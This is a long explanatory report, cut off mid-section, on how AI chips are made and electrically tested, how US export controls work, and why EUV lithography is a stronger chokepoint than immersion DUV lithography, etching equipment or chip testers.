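# Chip Test and Lithography Equipment in AI Export Controls: Allied Suppliers and the Reach of US Law

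## How AI chips are made and tested, and how exports are controlled

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to get a government's permission before shipping certain machines, parts, software or know-how to certain buyers abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to hold back China's production of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The controls work because few companies can build the machines, and the largest of them are based in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Most public attention has gone to lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and much less to testers. A tester, also called automatic test equipment (ATE), sends electrical signals into a chip and checks the response to sort working chips from faulty ones. How much leverage testers give governments over buyers, compared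 with lithography machines, depends partly on the stage of production at which each machine is used and partly on what the law means by controlling it.

### From design to finished accelerator

This section follows Nvidia's H200, which a US licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) uses as an example. The H200 is an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip but owns no chip factories, so it is made by TSMC, a Taiwanese "foundry" that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's engineers use electronic design automation software to arrange about 80 billion transistors, then send TSMC the resulting patterns.

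TSMC builds the circuits one layer at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, a coating machine spreads light-sensitive resist over it, and a lithography machine projects the pattern onto the resist. A developing machine washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine then cuts the film wherever the resist is gone. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The layers with the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells, because no rival has matched its light sources and optics. Coarser layers need only deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines are called "immersion DUV" machines because they shine the light through a film of water.

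A finished wafer holds around sixty copies of a processor as large as the H200's. Each copy is called a die, and some dies do not work. A wafer acceptance test first measures small structures on the wafer to see whether the manufacturing process ran to specification. Wafer test, also called wafer sort, then checks the dies themselves. A machine called a prober presses fine contacts against the dies so that a tester can check them. The American tester maker Teradyne (2026) describes the goal as a "known good die". Testing this early saves money because a bad die found on the wafer wastes only that die, while one found after packaging also wastes the memory and the packaging work.

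Packaging joins the good dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The H200 has six stacks. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In 2023 SK Hynix held 53 per cent of the market, Samsung 38 and Micron 9, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from CSIS, a Washington think tank. HBM has its own electrical tests. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* describes testers that cover memory from wafer sort through to validation of the final stack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises* covers an additional test of single dies, after cutting and before stacking. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack, so the extra test can save more than it costs.

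Once the package is complete, a handling machine places it in a socket for final test, where a tester checks it again. Heat has made this step harder. An engineer at Amkor, an American packaging and test company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test* that the packages in AI systems each draw between 300 and 2,000 watts, and that hot spots on one die can affect the performance of its neighbour. Many manufacturers add burn-in, which runs the chip under stress so that weak parts fail before they reach customers.

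System-level test comes last. The chip runs real software on a board much like the one it will work on. *HPC Chip Complexity Drives Need for Integrated Test Cell Solutions for SLT*, a 2026 presentation at the TestConX industry conference, describes the routine: boot an operating system, push high-speed data through the chip, check its performance at temperature and its power draw, then reboot and repeat. In Electronic Design's *System-Level Test for Next-Generation AI and HPC Devices*, Davette Berry, an executive at the Japanese tester maker Advantest, says some test sequences for advanced chips take 30 minutes to more than two hours per device. She gives the example of a manufacturer that makes a million devices a year and tests each one for 45 minutes. That adds up to 750,000 hours of testing, which would require 86 sockets running nonstop all year. Berry's figure is more than 100 because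 it allows for pauses.

Teradyne and Advantest, which both sell system-level testers, argue that AI chips need system-level testing because a chip can pass the ordinary electrical tests and still fail under sustained load. The companies have an interest in this conclusion, but the physical argument is plausible because a test that lasts seconds cannot reproduce the heat and data traffic of hours of work.

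| Step | Machine or product | Leading suppliers and home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (Germany/US) |
| Wafer fabrication | Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan), neither of which sells EUV |
| Wafer fabrication | Deposition, etching, coating, cleaning | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron, SCREEN (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
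| Wafer fabrication | Inspection and metrology | KLA (US); Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
| Wafer test and final test | Testers | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US) |
| Packaging | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Grinding, cutting and bonding machines | Disco (Japan); BESI (Netherlands); Hanmi (South Korea) |
| System-level test | System-level testers | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US) |

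Published maps of this industry do not always agree. CSIS lists Tokyo Electron under lithography, although the company makes the coating and developing machines used alongside a lithography machine, not the one that projects the pattern. The tester market is easier to describe. Advantest's *Annual Securities Report and Business Report* (2026) puts the company's share of the world tester market at 65 per cent in 2025, up from 58 per cent in 2024. Teradyne's *Annual Report to Shareholders 2025* (2026) names Advantest first among its competitors, followed by two smaller firms, SPEA of Italy and Cohu of the United States.

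In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed the ten largest makers of chipmaking equipment by revenue, including Advantest and Teradyne. Four were headquartered in the United States, four in Japan and two in the Netherlands, but some manufactured much of their equipment elsewhere. CSET noted that Applied Materials did about half of its manufacturing in Singapore, and Teradyne relies largely on contract manufacturers with significant operations in Malaysia. A machine sold by an American company may therefore never have been in the United States, which complicates the law considerably.

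### Two meanings of "test equipment"

People in the industry use "test" loosely for two different jobs. Inspection and metrology machines use light or electron beams to examine wafers during fabrication, checking for particles and misplaced patterns and measuring line widths and film thickness. They can show that a layer looks right, but they do not operate the circuit. Electrical testers do the second job, which is to operate the circuit, so they can be used only once there is one.

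Inspection and electrical test equipment have different dominant suppliers, KLA for inspection and Advantest for electrical test. International trade statistics also separate the two. CSET's export figures use one customs code for instruments that measure and check semiconductor devices and wafers, and another for optical instruments that inspect them. The US export control list, however, has a single product group for "test, inspection and production equipment", so a statement that Washington restricts "test equipment" may refer to a KLA inspection machine rather than a tester. From here on, "test equipment" means electrical testers unless the text says otherwise.

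### Why designers need testers too

Chip testing begins with the chip's design. A modern processor has too few external contacts to check its billions of transistors from outside, so designers add circuits used only for testing. In the most common arrangement, called scan, the chip's internal storage cells link into long chains in test mode. The tester, a machine in the factory, shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into the chains, lets the chip run briefly, then shifts the result out and compares it with the correct answer. Other circuits, known as built-in self-test, generate and check patterns on the chip itself.

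Design software produces the test patterns. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Semiconductors Require An Integrated Test Solution* reports that the depth of scan patterns used to double every three years and is moving towards a tenfold increase over the same period. Synopsys sells a way to send test patterns through a chip's ordinary high-speed connections, so that engineers can reuse them on the production tester, in system-level test and in the finished product.

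Designers also need testers when the first samples come back from the foundry. A new chip rarely works perfectly, so engineers run the samples at varying voltages, speeds and temperatures to find out whether each failure comes from the design, the manufacturing process or the test program. They have to do this before they can correct the design or approve it for volume production. Advantest sells a product, SiConic, to automate part of this validation.

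Chip designers can influence tester sales without buying the machines themselves. Teradyne distinguishes the "specifying" customer, often a company that designs chips without making them, from the purchasing customer, which orders and receives the machine. In 2025 two specifying customers accounted for 12 and 10 per cent of Teradyne's revenue. The purchaser may be a foundry or one of the outsourced assembly and test companies that package chips for others. Because the buyers relevant to export controls are spread across the industry, a rule aimed only at wafer factories could leave a design house or packaging company in the same country free to import the same tester.

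### What it means to control an export

The relevant US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

An exporter has to establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR", a test set out in slides from the ESD Alliance (2026), a trade body for design-software companies. Everything physically in the United States or passing through it is subject to the EAR, and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made goods are also covered, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled US content (the de minimis rule) or because their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment (the foreign direct product rule). A machine outside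 all these categories needs no US export licence, though separate provisions limit the help Americans may give to certain Chinese chip factories.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence. Items on the control list have a control number, the ECCN. Certain chipmaking machines, for example, are listed under 3B001, where the 3 stands for electronics and the B for the test, inspection and production group. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence. The rules also cover "technology", which includes the information needed to install, maintain and repair a machine, so a control can affect a machine the buyer already has.

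An item control requires a licence based on what the machine is and which country it is going to, regardless of the buyer. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, and usually on what the exporter knows about that. One example in the ESD Alliance slides is electronics software for a Chinese chip plant. The exporter needs a licence if it does not know whether the plant makes advanced-node chips, whose manufacturing process is fine enough to fall under the strictest rules. A newer end-use control took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

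An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. The best-known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that need a licence to receive certain exports, even when other buyers could receive the same goods without one. Some listings are stricter than others. For Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up accused of stealing an American company's designs, BIS required a licence for everything subject to the EAR and adopted a policy of denying applications. CSET judged that the listing effectively halted the company's development. When BIS listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020, it applied that policy only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres and below, and CSET called the result a limited control. Subsidiaries of listed companies are another gap. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend end-user controls to listed companies' affiliates,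 then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

How much a licence requirement restricts exports also depends on its licensing policy, which tells officials how to treat applications. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal, and under a policy of denial, an applicant has almost no chance of success. In January 2026 BIS kept the licence requirement for sending the H200 chip to China but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States that meet certain conditions. One condition is that shipments of the product to China stay at or below half the volume sold for use in the United States. Another is that an independent American laboratory confirms the chips'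 specifications, which is a check on the exporter's paperwork and is separate from manufacturing tests. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. Counts of denied licences therefore understate how many exports a strict policy prevents.

### Why Washington restricts chips and the machines that make them

The stated US purpose is to stay ahead of China in AI and to keep American technology out of uses that threaten national security. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, and the first broad controls followed within weeks. The stated aims have changed little under a different president. BIS gave US "technological superiority" as an objective in its January 2026 rule, and in November BIS (2026) again cited national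 security when it restricted remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster describes the longer effort as an attempt to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, because a ban on chips loses its effect once Chinese factories can make equivalents. CSIS accordingly reads the 2022 controls as a sequence that cut off the chips, then the software and machinery for making them, then the components China might use to build its own machinery. Officials treat chips and equipment differently. In a BIS announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended controlled sales of the H200 chip on the ground that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On equipment, the administration has leaned toward tighter controls. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025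 calls for closing loopholes in the controls on sub-systems for chipmaking machines, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

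## What makes a machine a chokepoint, and why lithography is one

A licence requirement hurts a buyer only if the buyer cannot get the machine, or another that does the same job, from somebody else. An input with that property is a chokepoint: it is essential, comes from so few suppliers and is so hard to replace that the governments over those suppliers can deny it to a buyer. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, argued that chipmaking equipment suits export controls because few firms make it and because the machines are uniquely difficult to copy. CSET had given much the same reasons in 2022. Both reasons matter, but they leave out the machines a buyer already owns and the politics among the supplying countries. A fuller test has five conditions:

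- The buyer cannot make its product in useful quantities without the input.
- Few companies supply the input, and they sit in few countries.
- A new supplier, or a way of doing without the input, would take years to develop.
- The buyer's existing stock will run down or wear out before a substitute arrives.
- The governments over the suppliers are able to act together, and willing to.

A factory uses up the chemicals it stockpiles, but a machine can run for decades if somebody maintains it. Stockpiled machines therefore stop being enough only when the factory wants to expand beyond them, needs a better model, or can no longer get spare parts and repairs.

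Joint action matters because a buyer refused in one country can turn to another. CSET noted that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for coordinating such controls, had 42 members, including Russia, which made it slow and sometimes unable to add new controls. A government may also have less power over its own companies than it appears to. The three largest American toolmakers told investors that, if needed, they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their factories abroad.

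A chokepoint persists for an excluded buyer even when supply is plentiful for everyone else, unlike a production bottleneck, which is a temporary shortage. In 2023, for example, TSMC could not package AI chips as fast as Nvidia wanted them. Every customer waited, and the shortage eased as TSMC spent time and money building more packaging lines.

Market dominance is not enough to create a chokepoint either, unless rivals would need years to replace the lost supply. Chinese firms dominate the production of solar cells and of the equipment for making them, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes, but that equipment is less sophisticated than chipmaking equipment. A country cut off from it could probably rebuild its own industry, at a higher price.

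### How an EUV machine makes and focuses light

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and no ordinary lamp or laser produces it with enough power for a factory, so the machine makes it from a plasma.

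As McGuire describes it, a high-energy laser in an EUV machine fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, each a quarter the width of a human hair. The laser vaporises each droplet into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and a curved mirror gathers the light and sends it towards the mask.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that their faint reflections add up. Each mirror still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth. McGuire writes that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest imperfection would be less than two centimetres tall.

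Because of these losses, engineers care a lot about the power of the light source. With a weak source, each exposure takes longer and the machine prints fewer wafers an hour. A laboratory can make EUV light, and even print a test pattern with it, and still be far from building a machine that a chipmaker could afford to run.

The mask is also a mirror. It and the wafer move past a narrow band of light in opposite directions, and the machine has to keep them synchronized to within the width of two or three atoms. The finished machine has more than 100,000 parts, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes three Boeing 747s to ship.

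### Immersion DUV and the limit on resolution

In an immersion DUV machine, a laser passes an electrical discharge through a gas containing argon and fluorine to produce light at 193 nanometres, a wavelength that lenses can still focus. A film of water lies between the last lens and the wafer. Without it, the most steeply angled rays, which carry the finest detail, would reflect back into the lens and the image would be less sharp.

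A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to a focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the angle of the lighting and the chemistry of the resist. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. The table sets k1 at 0.28 for every machine, so that only the light and the optics differ.

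| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Calculation | Smallest half-pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 0.28 × 193 / 0.93 | 58 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 | 40 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33 | 11.5 |
| High-NA EUV (ASML's newest type) | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.55 | 6.9 |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but a standard EUV machine prints only about three and a half times finer than an immersion machine because its mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light. Immersion machines have little room to improve. ASML's advanced DUV machines resolve slightly under 38 nanometres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. By the resolution formula, that implies a k1 of about 0.27, close to the physical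 minimum. To print much finer features with DUV, a chipmaker has to pattern a single layer in several rounds.

### Printing one layer several times

In the simplest form of multiple patterning, a chipmaker splits a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second image has to line up almost exactly with the first, because a small error makes the gaps uneven and can ruin the circuit. Engineers call this alignment "overlay". For ASML's best immersion machines, The Asia Business Daily gives an overlay figure of 1.3 nanometres, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives 2.5 nanometres.

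Self-aligned patterning avoids some of the alignment problem. The factory prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The film on either side of each line remains, leaving twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process gives four times as many lines, so a half-pitch of 40 nanometres becomes 20 and then 10. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has filed patents on this fourfold version, which might let it produce advanced chips without EUV machines, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The method produces long parallel lines, so the factory usually needs further exposures to cut them into separate parts of a circuit.

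Repeated exposures slow production and reduce the number of working chips. ASML's flagship immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine can complete that layer on only about 80 wafers an hour. Each pass also adds another chance of a defect. Suppose, for illustration, that a die has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each pass. Over ten difficult layers, about 90 per cent of dies survive if each layer needs one pass, but only 67 per cent survive if each needs four.

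Chipmakers have nevertheless used the method successfully. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, a year before commercial production with EUV machines began. (Names such as "7 nanometres" identify a generation of manufacturing process and no longer match any particular measurement on the chip.) SMIC reached 7 nanometres with ASML's DUV machines, which CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says SMIC had stockpiled before restrictions took effect.

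How much further DUV can go is less certain. Tom's Hardware describes 5 nanometres as theoretically possible with multiple patterning. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) concludes that China cannot effectively pursue anything finer than 7 nanometres without EUV. Both can be true, because a factory can sometimes make a chip at a cost and yield that no commercial rival would accept. EUV is therefore essential for making the finest chips cheaply and in volume. Immersion DUV is essential to a wider range of production, because even factories with EUV machines use DUV for most layers, and a Chinese factory without EUV has to use DUV for the finest layers too.

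### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for commercial production until 2019. Low and colleagues stress how long and expensive this development was. ASML tried making its plasma from xenon before it settled on tin. Three of its largest customers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in the company to keep the work going. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, failed to turn EUV technology into a machine that could print wafers reliably and profitably.

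ASML's position also depends on companies that would be hard to duplicate. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics through a subsidiary that works only with ASML and in which ASML owns 24.9 per cent. Trumpf, another German company, supplies the lasers that strike the tin. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. A competitor would therefore need to find or develop other sources for the optics and the light source before it could assemble a machine.

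This supply chain gives the US government leverage over a Dutch product. McGuire told Congress that ASML's advanced machines contain highly sophisticated components that only American firms make. He had reason to emphasise American leverage because he was arguing for wider use of US rules on foreign-made goods, but Cymer's role supports his claim for EUV machines.

ASML has competitors in DUV lithography, but it faces little competition in immersion, the most advanced kind. Low and colleagues put its share of the immersion market at 98.7 per cent, and the only other supplier they consider is Nikon. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. If the market share counts machines, Nikon's share at that volume would be about two a year. Nikon and Canon are stronger competitors in older kinds of lithography,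 which chipmakers use for less demanding layers and older chips.

### What China already owns

China has no EUV machines. The United States persuaded the Dutch government to stop the first sale in 2019, before any machine had shipped, and none has entered China since. The Dutch government's refusal was enough because only one company sells the machines.

Immersion DUV is a much weaker chokepoint. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues, and Dutch licensing still lets some immersion models through. CSIS concluded that Chinese chipmakers had bought early because they expected tighter controls. It cited the heads of ASML and ASM International, who told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML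 machines for three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026).

Those machines still need servicing. McGuire said in November 2025 that allied companies kept staff at advanced Chinese factories, and that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing. That claim is untested, and Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff. Tom's Hardware reports that they use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines working. Cutting off servicing would therefore probably cause more breakdowns and lower output over time, but might not stop production immediately.

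EUV thus meets all five conditions. Immersion DUV is essential, comes almost entirely from one company and is hard to copy, but China has a stockpile that may last for years, and the Netherlands and Japan have not agreed to stop every sale or repair. How well immersion DUV works as a chokepoint depends heavily on what those governments do next and on how quickly China can build its own machines.

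### Chinese DUV machines

China set out to replace these imports well before the main US controls. A government roadmap from September 2015, which CSIS examined, called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. It also set a target for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020.

For most of that time, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, was responsible for the work. SMEE sold machines for packaging chips, where patterns are coarse, but struggled to sell machines for making the chips themselves. Tom's Hardware describes its 90-nanometre machine as in mass production by May 2025, but Low and colleagues found negligible sales. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a machine with a resolution of 110 nanometres, which suggests that its dependable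 products were still far behind the most advanced machines.

A younger company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. It was founded in 2022 as an offshoot of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine by September 2025. The machine is designed for the 28-nanometre generation, and the *Financial Times* compared it with a model ASML introduced in 2008.

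Small-scale production followed in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, began making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. In September the *Financial Times* reported instead that Yuliangsheng itself would produce 12 by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) compares the two targets and notes that the reports attribute the work to different companies. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so neither the number of machines nor the corporate structure is certain. Even 12 machines would be less than a tenth of what ASML shipped in 2025.

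Output is also a weak measure of quality. JP Morgan analysts quoted in The Straits Times distinguished between building a handful of machines and building ones that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay. TrendForce reports that factories are trying Yuliangsheng's machine on simpler chips first, although it is eventually meant for advanced AI chips. SMIC and other buyers still use ASML machines for production. TNW cites a UBS analysis from September 2026 that put Chinese lithography roughly where ASML stood in 2004.

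The machines also rely on foreign parts. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. Chinese firms also trail in light sources, where Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate. Huawei's investment arm has invested in domestic makers of both components. Until those suppliers catch up, a foreign government that could cut off the remaining imports would still have some control over Chinese production.

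### Chinese EUV prototypes

China has also built a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce (2025), relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that a team completed it in early 2025 using components from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Project sources told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML engineers. About 100 recent graduates were taking parts from existing machines and learning to reproduce them.

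The clearest measurements are of the light source, where China is far behind ASML. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, using an electrical discharge to create the plasma. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* is harsher about the discharge method, calling China's version 15-year-old Western technology and 20 times less powerful. Only one EUV machine with that kind of source ever reached a customer, the Belgian research centre imec, in 2011. A second Chinese group uses a laser, as ASML does, and converts 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable light, compared with the roughly 5.5 per cent a commercial machine needs.

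In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled another light source, which it said had 90 per cent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put mass production three to five years away. At 15 watts, the source has a fortieth of the power of ASML's, so each exposure would take about 40 times as long with the same optics and resist. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suggested that such announcements may aim to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile. Other experts in the article pointed to Chinese research teams' need to show results and attract money.

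### How long replacement might take

Low and colleagues used this evidence to estimate when China might have its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use. They chose that milestone because a machine that makes only a few working chips would not relieve China's shortage. For EUV, one of their methods assumes China will need the 12 to 14 years that ASML took to get from prototype to that milestone. Counting from China's 2025 prototype, that gives 2037 to 2039. For domestic immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, their estimates cluster around 2035.

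The obvious weakness is that nearly all the data come from one company, ASML. Low and colleagues give several reasons China could move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked and can skip the dead ends. They can take apart imported DUV machines, hire people with experience at ASML and draw on a state fund with $48 billion to invest. Increasingly capable AI could help write the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine and reduce the number of physical experiments. Low and colleagues treat AI as a large source of uncertainty, and its effect can't be estimated from ASML's timetable.

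Other factors suggest a slower pace. ASML began with suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. Even in DUV lithography, Chinese firms supply less than 1 per cent of the resist used. Chipmakers also have to help improve a new machine by running real wafers through it, and Chinese factories long avoided domestic lithography machines because they lose money on every wafer a machine spoils. When a factory's other processes are unreliable too, its engineers may not be able to tell whether the lithography machine caused a fault.

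In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines remained pre-commercial for 13 years, so Patel could be right about EUV without China escaping the chokepoint any sooner. His forecast for immersion DUV does conflict with the 2035 date, and events since June favour a somewhat earlier one. Low and colleagues had named adoption by Chinese factories as the most valuable sign to watch, and SMIC has since bought domestic machines for testing. The evidence would be much stronger if SMIC used them to make chips for sale.

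### Etching and deposition

Etching and deposition machines are also very precise. McGuire notes that the best etching machines must stop at the right atomic layer across billions of features, and that some deposition machines build films one atomic layer at a time. But these machines don't project the circuit pattern, so they don't need anything like Zeiss's optics or an EUV light source. A factory can also try a new supplier's etching machine on one undemanding step, then move it to harder steps as the machine improves.

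More companies compete in these markets, with leading suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China also has strong firms in Naura and AMEC. Naura was the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA, according to Tom's Hardware. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was more than four times its revenue in all of 2020.

According to China's semiconductor industry association, Chinese firms supplied more than 40 per cent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, but only 18 per cent of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. Their share of all equipment was 35 per cent, above the government's target of 30 per cent. CSIS had put the overall share at 9.6 per cent in 2023, and Bernstein, an investment research firm, at about 15 per cent. These sources may count differently,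 so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but the share has clearly risen.

Chinese suppliers' rising share of purchases does not prove that their machines match foreign ones. Since the end of 2025 China has required new factory capacity to use domestic suppliers for at least half its equipment, so some sales reflect the rule rather than the buyer's preference. According to Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*, Chinese tools cannot replace American or European ones in advanced processes. McGuire likewise credited American and allied firms with the entire market for advanced etching and deposition machines in 2025. The most advanced of these machines may still be a chokepoint, but a less secure one than EUV, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all have to refuse the sale and China's own suppliers start from a stronger position than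 they do in lithography. Progress in etching and deposition also helps China work around the lack of EUV, since multiple patterning uses both to produce lines finer than a DUV machine can print.

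## How chip testers work and why two companies supply most of them

An electrical tester applies voltages to a chip's circuits and measures the response, as laboratory instruments have done for decades. No single part of it is as hard to copy as an EUV machine's light source or mirrors, but the tester must work on thousands of contacts at once, with timing accurate to tens of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while the chip draws a thousand amperes or more. It must also be cheap enough to run on every chip a factory makes. Advantest and Teradyne sell most of the machines that can do this, partly because the engineering is hard and partly because customers find it expensive to switch suppliers.

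### The parts of a tester

A production tester has two main parts, a workstation and a test head. The workstation runs the test program. The test head is a heavy box of circuit boards that sits against the prober or handler holding the chip. The boards carry the "pin electronics", which are organized into channels. Each signal contact on the chip connects to a channel containing a driver and a comparator. The driver sends a one or a zero at a chosen voltage, and the comparator registers the voltage coming back as a one or a zero. Many channels can also push a small current into the contact and measure the resulting voltage.

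Verigy's *Pin Scale 400 Datasheet* describes an older 64-channel card for the V93000. Verigy used to make the V93000, which is now Advantest's main processor tester. The largest test head had room for 64 cards, which would make 4,096 channels. Advantest has since fitted 256 channels on a card, up from 16 in 1999.

Timing circuits set when each driver switches and when each comparator takes its reading. At five billion bits a second, a bit lasts 200 picoseconds, and in that time a signal travels about three centimetres along a circuit board. If one wire is a centimetre longer than its neighbour, its signal arrives almost 70 picoseconds late, so the tester has to measure and correct for such differences on every channel.

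The ones and zeros come from pattern memory. Verigy's card held up to 224 million pattern steps. In the V93000, each channel has its own small processor, which reads its part of the pattern and controls its own timing. Advantest has kept this "test processor-per-pin" design through four generations of the machine (Advantest, 2024).

Separate power supplies feed the chip. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. At that current, a stray resistance of one ten-thousandth of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.125 volts, which could make a good chip fail the test. The supplies must also respond within microseconds when a test pattern starts and the current jumps.

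A tester connects to the chip through a probe card at wafer test and a socket at final test. The probe card is a board with thousands of fine needles or springs that match the contacts on one particular die. The socket sits on a circuit board designed for one particular package. The handler that loads the socket also presses a heated or cooled plate against the package. For AI chips, the plate often needs liquid cooling because the chip can heat up faster than air can carry the heat away.

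### Testing one AI processor

A processor such as Nvidia's H200 is tested in much the same way as any large digital chip. After the prober presses the probe card onto the die, the tester checks each contact by pushing a tiny current through it. A protective diode inside the chip should hold the voltage at around 0.6 volts. A reading near zero means a short circuit, and a reading at the tester's upper limit means the probe needle is not touching. The tester then raises the supply voltage and measures how much current the idle chip draws. A die with a serious short fails this test within a fraction of a second.

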